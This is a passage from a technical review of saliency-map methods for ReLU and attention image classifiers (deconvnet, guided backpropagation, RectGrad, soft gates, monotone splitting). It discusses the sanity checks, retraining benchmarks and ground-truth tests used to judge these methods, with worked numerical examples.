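Results for guided backpropagation therefore don't automatically apply to the deconvnet. Adebayo and colleagues did not test the deconvnet. They mention it as the method that guided backpropagation builds on, and they cite Nie and colleagues' theoretical result for it.

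### The deconvnet with random weights

Sixt and colleagues did include the deconvnet. They randomised VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from the last layer to the first and used SSIM to compare the maps for 200 ImageNet photographs. The methods fell into two groups. The deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP were in the group that failed, where the maps hardly changed and SSIM was close to 1 even after some convolutional layers were random.

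The gradient passed. DeepLIFT, which propagates differences between the network's values on the image and on a reference image, was the only method with a modified backward rule to pass. Guided backpropagation failed even though it uses the forward masks, so missing masks can't be the general cause of the failures.

This is direct evidence that the deconvnet's maps of class scores depend little on the upper layers. It is weaker evidence about projections from hidden units, because the path from a hidden unit to the pixels does not pass through the layers above that unit. Randomising everything above layer 3 cannot change a layer 3 projection, so the lack of change is not a flaw in the method.

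### Products of non-negative matrices

Sixt and colleagues explain some of the failures with a theorem about matrix products. A backward pass multiplies the signal by one matrix for each layer. If every entry in these matrices is zero or positive, their product approaches a matrix of rank one, whose columns all point in the same direction. Changing the starting signal then changes only the strength of the map.

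Suppose that every layer has the matrix

A = [2 1; 1 2]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A backward pass for class 1 starts with (1, 0), and one for class 2 starts with (0, 1).

| Number of layers | Map for class 1 | Map for class 2 | Angle between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 37° |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 13° |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 4° |

The two classes use different inputs, but after three layers their maps are almost the same. The columns of each new product are positive mixtures of the old columns, and a positive mixture of two directions always lies between them, so the range of possible directions shrinks with every layer.

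The theorem requires the sequence of matrices to approach a limit that has no zero column and no two columns at right angles. This condition would fail if, for example, each class had its own path through the network, because the matrices would be diagonal and the maps would never merge. Convolutions with small filters slow the merging because distant positions do not mix at first. In a simulation of matrix chains shaped like VGG-16, products of positive matrices still converged to a single direction, within rounding error, after only seven multiplications.

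### What the theorem covers

The proof applies to the z⁺-rule, which some versions of LRP and several related methods use. This rule divides a unit's value among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions and ignores the negative ones, so all its matrices are non-negative.

The deconvnet also keeps only positive values, but it sets negative values to zero only after multiplying the signals by all the weights and adding the results. If signals of 3 and 2 reach a lower unit through weights of 1 and −1, the deconvnet gives that unit 3 − 2 = 1, whereas a rule that dropped the negative weight would give it 3. The deconvnet's matrices therefore contain negative entries, as do those of guided backpropagation, so the theorem does not apply to either method. Sixt and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that the extra ReLU "results in a different failure", and refer to Nie and colleagues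 for the theory.

Changing one sign in the example shows how the backward ReLU can have a similar effect. Every layer now has the matrix [2 −1; 1 2]. If all units are active, the gradient uses this matrix unchanged. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation also set negative signals to zero between layers.

| Number of layers | Angle between the gradient maps | Angle between the deconvnet maps |
|---|---|---|
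| 1 | 90° | 90° |
| 2 | 90° | 63° |
| 3 | 90° | 37° |
| 4 | 90° | 10° |
| 5 | 90° | 0° |

After three layers, for example, the gradient maps are (2, 11) and (−11, 2), while the deconvnet maps are (2, 11) and (−4, 8). The backward ReLU removes the negative signals that distinguished the two classes. This is only an illustration, since with other matrices the deconvnet maps might never converge, and gradient maps can converge too. For the matrix [2 −1; −1 2], the gradient maps after three layers are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), which are nearly opposite but would look almost the same if displayed as absolute values.

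The evidence of convergence for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation is empirical. Sixt and colleagues sent two random signals backward from a high layer and measured the cosine similarity between them as they moved down through the network. A similarity of 1 means the signals point in the same direction. Over 1,000 such runs, every method except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient times input reached a typical similarity of at least 0.99.

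Some similarity is unavoidable once a ReLU has made both signals non-negative. Two independent Gaussian signals have a similarity of about 0 before a ReLU and 0.32 after it. A value of 0.99 is far above that. But in convolutional layers, the measure compares the mixture of features at each position separately. It can be close to 1 even if one signal is strong on the left of the image and the other on the right, so two classes with high similarity could still produce bright areas in different places.

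Their comparison of two classes in the unaltered VGG-16 covers this gap because it uses the finished maps. The failing methods again gave almost identical pictures for the two classes.

### The influence of the task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the earlier results may come from the choice of images. An MNIST image contains only a digit. Maps from a trained network and a random one could both reasonably highlight that digit, so their similarity does not prove that the method is unaffected by the network. ImageNet photographs, which usually have one main object near the centre, could cause the same problem. The task is a confounder because it determines both the trained weights and the images used for the comparison.

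They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network needs only part of the image:

| Images | What the network learned | Guided maps |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, half of them with the lower part deleted | Whether part of the image is missing | Clearly different from a random network's |
| Digits with an added rectangle, a circle or nothing | One network learned the digit, another the addition | Each network's map marks the object it needs |
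| Pairs of ImageNet photographs | The class of the photograph that belongs to one of five chosen classes | The trained network's map marks only the relevant photograph |

In the last experiment, a random network and one not trained on this task produced maps that marked both photographs. Gradient maps also passed in all three cases. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that these tests give no reason to prefer the gradient to guided backpropagation. They did not test the deconvnet.

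Their examples refute the claim that guided maps are independent of the model. The examples are weaker evidence about the upper layers, because Yona and Greenfeld compared whole networks rather than randomising layers from the top down. A network trained to find rectangles can differ from a digit classifier in its earliest filters, and guided maps depend on those filters, so the results are compatible with the findings of Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps by eye.

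### Noise and surviving activations

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) criticise the test itself in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Several of them helped develop LRP, which does poorly on the test, but readers can check their two main objections independently.

One concerns SSIM. For two patches A and B, it is

SSIM = (2μ_A μ_B + C₁)/(μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) · (2σ_AB + C₂)/(σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

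where μ is a patch's average, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants. If the variances are equal and the constants negligible, the second factor is simply the correlation between the patches. Two patches of independent noise have a correlation of about zero, so their SSIM is also about zero, which is the best possible result in this test. A "method" that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would pass perfectly.

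Gradients of ReLU networks resemble noise, and part of the gradient's good result on the test may come from this resemblance. The gradient is by definition the derivative of the network that the weights define, so the test is not needed to establish that it depends on them. The test can't show whether a viewer learns anything useful from the changes.

The other objection is that randomising the top layers does not erase what the lower layers have already selected. Suppose two units just below the random layers have activations of 10 and 1, and each gets a random Gaussian weight with the same spread. The first unit still makes the larger contribution, in absolute value, about 94% of the time. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank before and after the change. Binder and colleagues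 randomised everything above layer 12 in VGG-16 and found that uniform surfaces such as a lake stayed blank in the LRP maps.

Networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's input past that layer unchanged, retain even more. In ResNet-34, the class scores before and after randomising a single layer were significantly correlated, so a faithful map should also have stayed partly the same.

Both objections are convincing reasons not to rank methods by this test, but they do not show that a faithful map should stay almost identical. Top-down randomisation leaves the lower layers' switches and forward masks intact, so a map that mostly reflects them will stay the same even if it is not faithful. The comparison between two classes is again useful here because it involves no random weights, and the deconvnet and guided maps still barely changed.

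Zheng and colleagues suggest a different reading of such maps, in which a modified backward pass shows the input information the network uses to make its decision rather than how much each pixel contributed. Under this reading, similar maps for two classes are not a fault, because both decisions can use the same information. But the maps still don't show why the network chose one class over another. Researchers continue to use sanity checks to judge heat maps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists failed sanity checks among the common failure modes and links these modes to the assumptions that produce them.

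### Deleting pixels and retraining

Region perturbation keeps the original network, so the score can fall simply because the altered image looks strange. Hooker and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced a test that avoids this by retraining. They call it ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a map for every image and rank its pixels.
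2. Replace a fixed share of the highest-ranked pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy.
4. Repeat with other shares, and compare the result with that of a random ranking.

If the map found the important pixels, a network retrained without them should do badly. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels removed, because accuracy varies between training runs.

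Guided backpropagation did worse than the random ranking, according to Sixt and colleagues' summary of the results. So did integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one. In a later ROAR experiment on CIFAR-10, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that accuracy under guided backpropagation's ranking did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed. These results for guided backpropagation do not show how the deconvnet would perform.

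One likely reason a map can do worse than chance is that the deleted pixels leave a visible gap. If a map marks exactly the strokes of a handwritten 7 and the test paints them grey, the 7 is still legible. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) objects more generally that the retrained network can use the positions of missing pixels as cues. Guided backpropagation draws thin outlines, so its gaps could be especially informative, whereas randomly scattered gaps contain no information about the class.

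Blurry maps, by contrast, have an advantage because removing the pixels they mark takes out whole areas and leaves less of an outline. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), which became a workshop paper in 2026, reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps in ROAR and a related measure called ROAD. The CIFAR-10 results are consistent with this bias. Grad-CAM's coarse maps did well, and smoothing another method's maps raised its result to about the same level.

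Retraining also means that the test scores a map of one network by the accuracy of another. Suppose a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, and a map correctly marks the water. Once the water is removed, a new network can learn to recognise the hull instead and remain accurate, so the map gets a bad score although it was right about the original network. Hooker and colleagues note that redundant features cause a similar problem, since accuracy might not fall until all of them are removed.

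### Questions about known objects

A more direct approach uses images for which the right answer is known. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) starts from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with questions about them. Each scene contains three to ten simple objects of varying shape, size, colour and material on a plain grey surface.

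A network learns to answer questions about the original CLEVR images. For the evaluation, Arras and colleagues generated another 10,000 images and recorded which pixels belong to the objects relevant to each question. The 39,761 simple questions each have a single target, such as the only small sphere. The other 100,000 questions can involve counting objects, comparing them or describing their positions, so several objects may be relevant.

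Two scores compare a map with the pixels covered by the relevant objects. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total value that lies on those pixels. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the map's K highest-valued pixels that are among them, where K is the number of pixels the objects cover.

Suppose an image has ten pixels, and the target covers two of them. If a map gives these two pixels the values 4 and 3 and every other pixel a value of 1, its rank accuracy is 100%, but its mass accuracy is only 7/15, or 47%. Faint values all over the image therefore lower the mass score without affecting the rank score. A nearly uniform response, like the one Mahendran and Vedaldi saw in deconvnet maps of class scores, would mainly lower the mass score.

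The test has several advantages over tests on ImageNet photographs. It leaves the image and the network unaltered. The objects are in random places, so a map that always marks the centre will do poorly. The plain surface contains no clues to the answer. Different questions about one image can have different targets, so a map that always marks every object cannot do well on all of them.

The masks still depend on an assumption about how the network works. To find the only small sphere, for example, a network may have to check that the other objects are not small spheres, so a correct map might mark those objects too. When scoring maps, Arras and colleagues partly allow for this by assuming only that most of the relevance is on the target objects.

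They also use the design to question the common complaint that heat maps for different classes look alike. An ordinary classifier processes the image in the same way for every class and computes separate class scores only in its last layer. They therefore find the similarity unsurprising and suggest that the demand for class-specific maps may be overstated for such networks. But the last layer has different weights for each class, and a map that ignores them can't explain the difference between two scores.

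In CLEVR, the question affects the values inside the network, so the processing changes with the target. This should help guided backpropagation, which uses the forward masks, but may not help the deconvnet, whose ReLU rule doesn't use them. Suppose the network combines the question with the image only after its last pooling layer. The question then changes which units are active, but not the weights or the switches. If "What colour is the sphere?" and "What colour is the cube?" both have the answer "red", the deconvnet starts from the same output and uses the same weights and switches for both. Whatever the network has learned, the deconvnet's two maps are therefore identical apart from their strength, although the targets are different objects.

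### How a map can fail one test and pass another

The 2022 criticism by Binder and colleagues began with a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did much worse than the gradient when they randomised weights, but substantially better when they replaced the highest-ranked patches of an image with blurred copies. Blurring barely alters flat areas and mainly destroys edges, so the second test favours maps that rank edges first.

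Two imaginary methods that don't use the network help show how the tests differ. One always draws the edges of the image, and the other draws random noise.

| Test | Edge drawing | Random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Randomise the weights | Fails, because it never changes | Passes, because its SSIM is about zero |
| Blur the highest-ranked patches | Probably does well, because edges matter to most classifiers | No better than a random ranking |
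| Delete pixels and retrain | Probably does badly, because the gaps preserve the outlines | Equal to the random baseline |
| CLEVR-XAI | Marks all the objects, whatever the question | Scores about the target's share of the image area |

Guided backpropagation's results in the first three tests match those of the edge drawing. This supports the view that much of a guided map is an outline of the image. It does not show that guided maps and edge drawings are equivalent, since the guided maps in Yona and Greenfeld's experiments changed with the task the network had learned. The deconvnet's results were partly similar. It failed the randomisation test of Sixt and colleagues, but had earlier beaten the gradient in Samek and colleagues' region perturbation with 9-pixel squares.

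## Later backward rules for rectified units (2019 to 2026)

The deconvnet and guided backpropagation make clear pictures partly by discarding negative signals, including those that strongly affect the chosen unit. Researchers have since looked for rules that also give clear pictures but use more of what the network computed on the image. One approach selects units by their contribution to the score. Others soften the forward mask or split the network into two parts that keep positive and negative evidence separate.

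### Rectified Gradient

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) argue that gradient maps are noisy because irrelevant parts of an image also activate hidden units. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs with a 10 × 10 patch of random noise in the upper-left corner. The gradient was not zero in the patch, even though the patch is useless for classification. They call such maps untruthful, which is too strong, because a network can be sensitive to pixels that contain no information about the class, and the gradient correctly measures this sensitivity.

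Their method, Rectified Gradient or RectGrad, multiplies a unit's activation a by the signal s that arrives from above. The rule is:

- pass s on if a · s > τ, otherwise pass on 0.

The product estimates how much the unit contributes to the score, and τ is a threshold. At the pixels, RectGrad multiplies the signal by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

Kim and colleagues explain the choice of the product with the function f = a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄:

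| Unit | Activation a | Signal s | Contribution a · s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 4 | 0 | 1000 | 0 |

Unit 4 has the largest signal, 1000, but contributes nothing because it is inactive. The deconvnet would still pass that signal on, and it would probably dominate the map. With a threshold of 10, RectGrad keeps only unit 2.

Like the backward ReLU, RectGrad discards inhibition, so it drops unit 3 even though that unit has the largest effect on f. Kim and colleagues do this deliberately, because a classifier chooses the class with the highest score and they want the units that raise it. But f is −77 here, and a map based on unit 2 can't show why it is negative.

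### The deconvnet and guided rules as special cases

With τ = 0, RectGrad's ReLU rule is the same as the guided rule. A rectified unit's output is never negative, so a · s is positive only if the unit is active and the signal is positive. For the image (1, 2) in the three-unit network from the comparison with the gradient, the products are 6, 0 and −3. Only hidden unit 1 passes its signal on, which gives the guided map (2, 2) before multiplication by the pixel values.

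A higher threshold also removes weak positive contributions. For the image (2, 1), the products are 6, 1 and 0. A threshold of 0 keeps hidden units 1 and 2 and gives (3, 1), but a threshold of 2 keeps only hidden unit 1 and gives (2, 2).

To get the deconvnet's rule, Kim and colleagues replace a with a + ε, where ε is a small positive number:

- pass s on if (a + ε) · s > 0, otherwise pass on 0.

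Since a + ε is always positive, only the sign of s matters. They conclude that RectGrad generalises both older methods. This is exact for guided backpropagation, but the deconvnet requires changing the rule itself. At an inactive unit, a · s is 0 whatever the signal s is, so any threshold τ either blocks the signals at all inactive units or lets them all through, whereas the deconvnet blocks only the negative ones.

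### How well RectGrad did

Kim and colleagues set τ separately in each layer, at a percentile of that layer's products. They tried different percentiles on ImageNet photographs of a cabbage butterfly. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed and resembled those from guided backpropagation, probably because most activations are zero, which keeps the threshold close to zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps showed the butterfly and some of the flowers or grass around it. Above the 95th, they showed mainly the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues used the 98th percentile for most comparisons.

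They also retrained networks on CIFAR-10 after removing either the highest-ranked pixels (ROAR) or the lowest-ranked ones (KAR, "keep and retrain"). Each result summarises five levels of removal, with three networks per level. Lower is better in both columns:

| Ranking | ROAR | KAR |
|---|---|---|
| RectGrad | 0.5385 | 0.3382 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5408 | 0.4176 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.5504 | 0.4270 |
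| Random | 0.5562 | 0.4438 |
| Gradient | 0.5568 | 0.4455 |

The deconvnet was not among the baselines. RectGrad led by only 0.0023 in ROAR, which could be due to chance with so few networks, but by much more in KAR, where DeepLIFT came second with 0.3928. Guided backpropagation beat the random ranking here, although it had done worse than random in the original ROAR experiments. Kim and colleagues kept only the strongest values in the baseline maps, to make them about as sparse as RectGrad's, and this may partly explain the difference.

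They also claim that RectGrad avoids the partial image recovery that Nie and colleagues found in deconvnet and guided pictures. They argue that RectGrad breaks the assumptions of that theory, since the products a · s are not Gaussian and the threshold varies between layers. But a theorem's conclusion can hold even where its assumptions fail. Their experiment is better evidence. When they altered photographs slightly to change the predicted class, RectGrad's maps often changed a lot. However, as in the earlier panda example, the changed activations could have caused this rather than the new class.

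All these results come from the group that developed RectGrad. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024) also tested their own method, in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*. Like RectGrad, it keeps only some of the active units in the backward pass, in this case those that contribute more to the chosen class than to the other classes. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they measured the classifier's performance while adding pixels in order of importance (insertion, higher is better) and while removing them (deletion, lower is better). Their method scored 0.936 on insertion and 0.179 on deletion, against 0.920 and 0.275 for guided backpropagation and 0.822 and 0.255 for the gradient. They did not test the deconvnet.

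### A soft forward mask

A forward mask treats a unit with an input of 0.01 the same as one with an input of 10, and blocks a unit with an input of −0.01 completely. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, replace this abrupt switch with a gradual one. Their rule multiplies the signal by

Φ(z / τ)

where z is the unit's input and Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at z = 0. Here τ is the width of the transition. The forward pass stays the same, so the classifier's predictions do not change.

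If small changes to the image add normally distributed noise with standard deviation τ to z, the factor Φ(z / τ) is the probability that the unit is active. If the noise is also independent across units, the soft backward pass approximates the average gradient over similar images.

With a width of 1, the three-unit network gives this result for the image (1, 2):

| Hidden unit | Input z | Signal arriving | Soft factor | Soft rule passes on | Deconvnet passes on |
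|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.999 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.159 | 0.16 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | −3 | 0.841 | −2.52 | 0 |

The map is about (4.68, −0.69), much closer to the gradient, (5, −1), than the deconvnet's map, (3, 1), is. Both the soft rule and the deconvnet pass a signal through the inactive hidden unit 2, but the soft rule reduces it to 16% because the unit is some way from switching on. The soft rule also keeps most of the inhibition from hidden unit 3.

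The benefit of the soft rule is clearest near a threshold. When the image changes from (1, 1.1) to (1.1, 1), hidden unit 2 switches on and hidden unit 3 switches off. The gradient jumps from (5, −1) to (3, 1), while the soft map changes only from (4.04, −0.12) to (3.88, 0.04).

The factor depends on z but not on the signal, so the backward pass is linear for a given image. The soft maps of two units therefore add up to the soft map of their sum, which is also true of gradients but not of deconvnet maps. A very small width gives the gradient, while a very large one sets every factor to about 0.5, which amounts to ignoring the ReLUs. The experiments used a default width of 0.6, which gives the map (4.90, −0.90) in the example.

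### Results with soft gates

Satkiewicz and colleagues also soften max pooling. They divide the signal among all the positions in the window, with larger shares for larger values, instead of sending it all to the maximum. Their results therefore reflect both changes together.

They compared gradients with soft maps on 1,000 ImageNet validation images, using ResNet-50, VGG11 and PVT, an image classifier with attention layers. They used each kind of map in four procedures, including a single backward pass and an average over noisy copies of the image, and scored the results on five measures. Out of 60 comparisons, the soft maps were better in 46 and worse in seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. These are some of the results for a single backward pass through ResNet-50:

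| Measure | Gradient | Soft map |
|---|---|---|
| Infidelity (error in predicting how the score changes when parts of the image change; lower is better) | 83.3 | 6.0 |
| Focus (share of the map on photographs of the right class in a mosaic; higher is better) | 0.634 | 0.746 |
| Maximum sensitivity (relative change in the map after a tiny change to the image; lower is better) | 0.952 | 0.119 |

The improvement in sensitivity is expected, since the abrupt switches were removed. The evidence on class selectivity is less encouraging. The average correlation between the maps for the correct class and a random class was close to zero with both methods (0.032 for the gradient and 0.062 for the soft map), but positive and negative correlations can cancel in an average. The standard deviation was 0.42 for the soft maps and 0.23 for the gradient, so soft maps for two classes were often more strongly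 correlated, either positively or negatively.

The most striking pictures come from repeating the backward pass. Satkiewicz and colleagues add the soft map to the photograph, compute a new map from the result, and repeat this for five or ten steps. When they did this for the class "ostrich", necks, eyes and beaks appeared in photographs that contained no ostriches. Redrawing the photograph can't produce those features, so they must come from the network's weights. With ordinary gradients, the same procedure mostly produced noise.

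Satkiewicz and colleagues ran these tests on their own method but not on the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, so the results do not show whether soft gates are better than either. They also left hidden units, the original subject of deconvnet pictures, to future work.

### Splitting the network into two monotone parts

In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) rewrite a trained ReLU network f as the difference of two monotone functions, f = g − h. Raising an input never lowers the output of a monotone function. Evidence for the chosen score raises g, and evidence against it raises h.

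The method writes every value in the network as one number minus another. Positive weights keep the two numbers in their places and negative weights swap them, so the calculation never needs a negative weight. At a ReLU, it uses the identity

max(0, p − q) = max(p, q) − q

For the image (1, 2), the three hidden units become:

| Hidden unit | Input z | Input as a difference | Output as a difference |
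|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 − 0 | 3 − 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 − 2 | 2 − 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 − 1 | 2 − 1 |

With the output weights 2, 1 and −3, g is 2 · 3 + 1 · 2 + 3 · 1 = 11 and h is 2 · 0 + 1 · 2 + 3 · 2 = 8, so g − h is 3, the value of u. The gradient of g is (5, 3) and the gradient of h is (0, 4). Subtracting the second from the first gives the true gradient, (5, −1).

These two maps include what the backward ReLU removes at hidden unit 3, which inhibits u. The first pixel suppresses that unit, which accounts for 3 of the 5 in the map of g. The second pixel strengthens it, which accounts for 3 of the 4 in the map of h. The remaining 1 in the map of h comes from hidden unit 2, which is inactive, and an equal amount in g cancels it.

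This cancellation is also a weakness. Adding the same monotone function to g and h leaves f unchanged, so the network determines the difference between the two maps, which is the ordinary gradient, but not how much positive and negative evidence each map should show.

In a deep network, the numbers in both parts grow very large because nothing cancels. Zimmermann and Loho therefore subtract an amount set by a parameter α from the gradients at each layer. At α = 0 they get the gradients of the two parts, and at α = 0.5 they get a multiple of the original gradient. They also use the original network's forward masks in the backward pass.

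Intermediate values of α gave the best results. In a late layer of VGG-16, for example, the map's highest point was on the object in 89.8% of photographs at α = 0.5, 95.6% at α = 0.35 and 40.1% at α = 0. A random map scored 45.8%, so the unmodified split (α = 0) did not help find the object.

### A recent test that includes the deconvnet

Zimmermann and Loho tested their methods on 566 photographs with outlined objects, after using another 50 to choose layers and settings. One of the methods, SplitCAM, multiplies activations by the adjusted gradients of one part and sums the results over all feature maps. The table gives SplitCAM's results for a late and an earlier layer in the pointing game and in pixel flipping, a version of region perturbation that replaces pixels with the image average. Higher scores are better on both tests.

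| Method | Pointing, VGG-16 | Flipping, VGG-16 | Pointing, ResNet-18 | Flipping, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SplitCAM, late layer | 93.8% | 1.590 | 97.2% | 0.880 |
| SplitCAM, earlier layer | 83.6% | 2.404 | 74.7% | 1.395 |
| Guided backpropagation | 88.3% | 2.302 | 86.7% | 1.757 |
| Deconvnet | 62.9% | 1.715 | 66.6% | 1.203 |
| Random | 45.8% | 1.585 | 44.0% | 1.067 |

The deconvnet beat the random map on every measure here, but guided backpropagation was clearly better on both networks. Part of the gap on VGG-16 may come from the choice of layer, which Zimmermann and Loho optimised for guided backpropagation but not for the deconvnet.

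No single version of SplitCAM was best at everything. The version that located objects best on ResNet-18 did worse than random at pixel flipping, where guided backpropagation had the highest score. In the pointing game on ResNet-18, SplitCAM also had only a tiny lead over LayerCAM, a similar method that uses the original network and reached 97.1%.

Zimmermann and Loho also tested their own methods by replacing the weights of VGG-16's last three layers with random ones. SplitCAM's maps changed more than those of any baseline, but the pixel ranking in the maps from SplitLRP, which applies LRP to the split network, barely changed. Zimmermann and Loho attribute the stable ranking to the very large numbers in the split network. Another possible explanation is Sixt and colleagues' theorem on non-negative matrices, because the split network has only non-negative weights.

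### Guided backpropagation on electrocardiograms

Guided backpropagation is still used outside research on explanation methods. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a heart disorder in which an extra electrical pathway connects the upper and lower chambers. Doctors need to locate this pathway before they can destroy it. The team trained ReLU networks to place the pathway in one of 24 regions, using 8,842 electrocardiograms simulated with a model of one healthy person's heart.

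An electrocardiogram has 12 leads, which record the heart's electrical activity from different directions. Ragonesi and colleagues treated each recording as an image of 200 time steps by 12 leads, so each explanation map has a value for every lead at every time step. The network they explained was right for 95.03% of the test recordings. They compared guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the other two. They found that Grad-CAM marked broad areas across many leads, while guided backpropagation picked out particular leads, and they preferred Guided Grad-CAM.

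Their checks were mainly about medical plausibility:

- They analysed maps only for recordings that the network had classified correctly.
- They grouped recordings of similar shape within each region, and the expert who had generated the data inspected the maps.
- They compared the marked parts of the signal with the spread of electrical activity in the simulated heart.
- They added up the Guided Grad-CAM values for each lead. Lead V2 came out as the most important, which agreed with an earlier study using the same heart model.

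All three methods marked the QRS complex, the large spike produced when the heart's lower chambers activate. This is weak evidence that the maps are right, because the team had already trimmed the recordings to the part containing it. The earlier study had also found that the signal varies most in lead V2, so a method that mostly traces steep changes in the signal might rank that lead highest too. Agreement with an expert can't rule this out. Comparing maps for two different regions on the same recording, or examining the network's mistakes, would be a more direct test.

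### Smooth activations and attention layers

Zeiler and Fergus's argument for the backward ReLU and Kim and colleagues' proofs about the two older rules both depend on units whose outputs are never negative. Many newer networks use smooth activation functions that do not have this property. Two common ones are

SiLU(z) = z · σ(z) and GELU(z) = z · Φ(z)

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. For z = −2, SiLU gives about −0.24. A negative value can therefore be a correct reconstruction, and setting it to zero would introduce an error.

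The slope of these functions can also be negative. At z = −2, the slope of SiLU is about −0.09, so a positive signal of 1 becomes −0.09 in the true gradient. Guided backpropagation can rectify the signal before or after multiplying it by the slope. In a ReLU network, both orders give the same result because the slope is 0 or 1. With SiLU, rectifying the same signal before multiplying gives −0.09, and rectifying it after gives 0. A programmer can choose either order, or apply only max(0, s) as the deconvnet does, but the original argument no longer supports any of these choices.

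For SiLU, Satkiewicz and colleagues multiply the signal by σ(z), which is never negative and equals 0.12 at z = −2. Zimmermann and Loho suggest replacing smooth activations with small ReLU networks before splitting. With smooth activations, RectGrad's product of activation and signal still works as an estimate of contribution, but it is also positive when both are negative, so a threshold of 0 no longer gives the guided rule.

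Attention layers are a harder case because they have no rectified units. An attention layer computes weighted averages of values from different parts of the image. Both the values and the weights depend on the input, so changing the input can change the output through either or both. Suppose the values are 2 and −1 and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the output is 1.4. If the weights became 0.9 and 0.1 and the values stayed the same, the output would rise to 1.7.

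The true gradient includes the effects of both the values and the attention weights. The deconvnet has no rule for the weights, and it provides no reason to remove negative signals from the values, which can have either sign. Satkiewicz and colleagues keep the recorded weights fixed and send the signal back only through the values, so with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, a signal of 1 becomes 0.8 and 0.2. This treats the attention weights much as unpooling treats switches, as a record of where the information came from. The results were less consistent than for convolutional networks. On PVT, soft maps beat gradients in 13 of 20 comparisons and did worse in five. Zimmermann and Loho describe a way to split attention layers mathematically but leave applying their mapping methods to future work.
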